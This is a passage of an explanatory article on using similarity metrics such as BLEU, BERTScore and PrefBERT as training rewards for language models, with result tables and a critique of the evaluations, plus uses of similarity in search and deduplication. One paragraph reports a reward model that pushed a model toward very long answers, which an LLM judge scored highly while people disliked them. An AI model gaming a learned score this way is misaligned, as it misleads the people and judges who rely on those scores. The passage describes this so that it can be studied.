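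Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. The reward was the BLEU score against a reference. The training data were the 5,000 requests, from a pool of 50,000, on which the untrained model had scored lowest. GPT-4.1 mini judged the trained models on four sets of test requests. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
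| None beyond the starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references for as many steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model, and random rewards brought no comparable gain. But ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references directly, did about as well as BLEU or better over the same number of steps. Much of the improvement may therefore come from good reference answers, with BLEU as one of several ways to learn from them.

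The choice of references again made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, references from Claude gave an average of 42.4, while Gemini's gave 34.6, barely above the untrained model. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained model and the one trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. Counting ties, one judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second judge preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so the BLEU-trained model won more often with this judge only if fewer than 5% of pairs were ties. On the 63 pairs where both judges had a clear preference, their agreement had a kappa of 0.34. The comparison makes a disastrous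 loss of quality unlikely, but it is too small and noisy to show that the two models were equally good.

Chang and colleagues also checked the models' factual claims against web search results. On two sets of questions, the BLEU-trained model did better than the one trained with a reward model, and on a third it did about as well. This is some evidence that it had learned more than surface wording.

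Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) had less success with similarity rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, and proposed a scorer called PrefBERT instead. It encodes the reference and the candidate together in one embedding and uses that to predict a quality rating. They trained it on about 19,000 answers with references and ratings from 1 to 5, so unlike BERTScore, it can learn which differences from a reference matter to raters.

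Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. GPT-4 rated the answers, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 requests without seeing the models' names.

| Reward | GPT-4 gave 4 or 5 out of 5 | People gave 4 or 5 out of 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 48% | 41% | 180 |
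| PrefBERT | 71% | 51% | 258 |
| Reward model without a reference | 72% | 32% | 710 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made the model worse according to GPT-4's ratings but slightly better according to the human ratings. PrefBERT did best in the human ratings, but its lead is uncertain. Its overall figure of 51% can't be an average of its results on the three sets of requests, which were 60%, 55% and 55%, because it is lower than all three. The annotators also ranked the answers, and the overall win rates calculated from those rankings were almost equal, at 17.4% for PrefBERT and 17.1% for ROUGE-L.

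The reward model in the last row encouraged very long answers, which GPT-4 rated highly and people disliked. So training can raise a learned score, like a similarity score, without improving the answers, and an LLM judge may not detect this.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore more likely worked poorly as rewards for Li and colleagues because of the references than because, as they suggest, the scores hardly changed during training. GRPO divides by the spread within each group, so a narrow range does no harm unless the remaining differences are mostly noise. Many of the references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an old OpenAI model, while the Qwen model they started from already followed instructions well. Fine-tuning on those references cut the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 from 53% to 14%. Chang and colleagues started from less polished models, which had more to learn from their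 references, and found that BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU as a reward. A similarity reward evidently needs references better than what the model can already write.

A score used to train a system is a poor test of that system. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate translation systems with any metric used in training them.

### Tasks in which similarity is the goal

Some tasks, such as search, call for a measure of similarity rather than quality. A search system has to find passages on the same subject as a query. Cosine similarity between whole texts suits this well because it responds strongly to topic, which is also why it is poor at ranking answers to the same question. It works less well when the right passage depends on a number or a negation. In those cases, a second program or a person has to read the search results.

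Similarity scores are also good for detecting near-duplicates. Developers remove repeated documents from training data and look for test questions that have leaked into it. A duplicate detector should flag the explanation of 180 that has "sum" in place of "product", even though the change makes it wrong. N-gram overlap works for copied text with small edits, but paraphrases and translations need embeddings. Either method needs a threshold above which two texts count as duplicates, preferably chosen by checking pairs that people have labelled.

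Researchers can also measure diversity by comparing a system's outputs with one another, without any reference. *References Matter* did this for summaries of the same document and found that different language models wrote more similar summaries than different people did, especially in grammar and meaning. The WMT organisers used chrF this way to find the passages that systems had translated most differently, so annotators didn't have to rate near-identical translations.

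For these uses, a score should be checked against people's judgments of similarity. Whole-text cosine's success in measuring shared content in the UPHELD conversations is therefore relevant evidence, while its failure to track reasonableness doesn't matter here. A diversity score still has to be read together with a measure of quality, because five unrelated wrong answers are more diverse than five versions of the right one.
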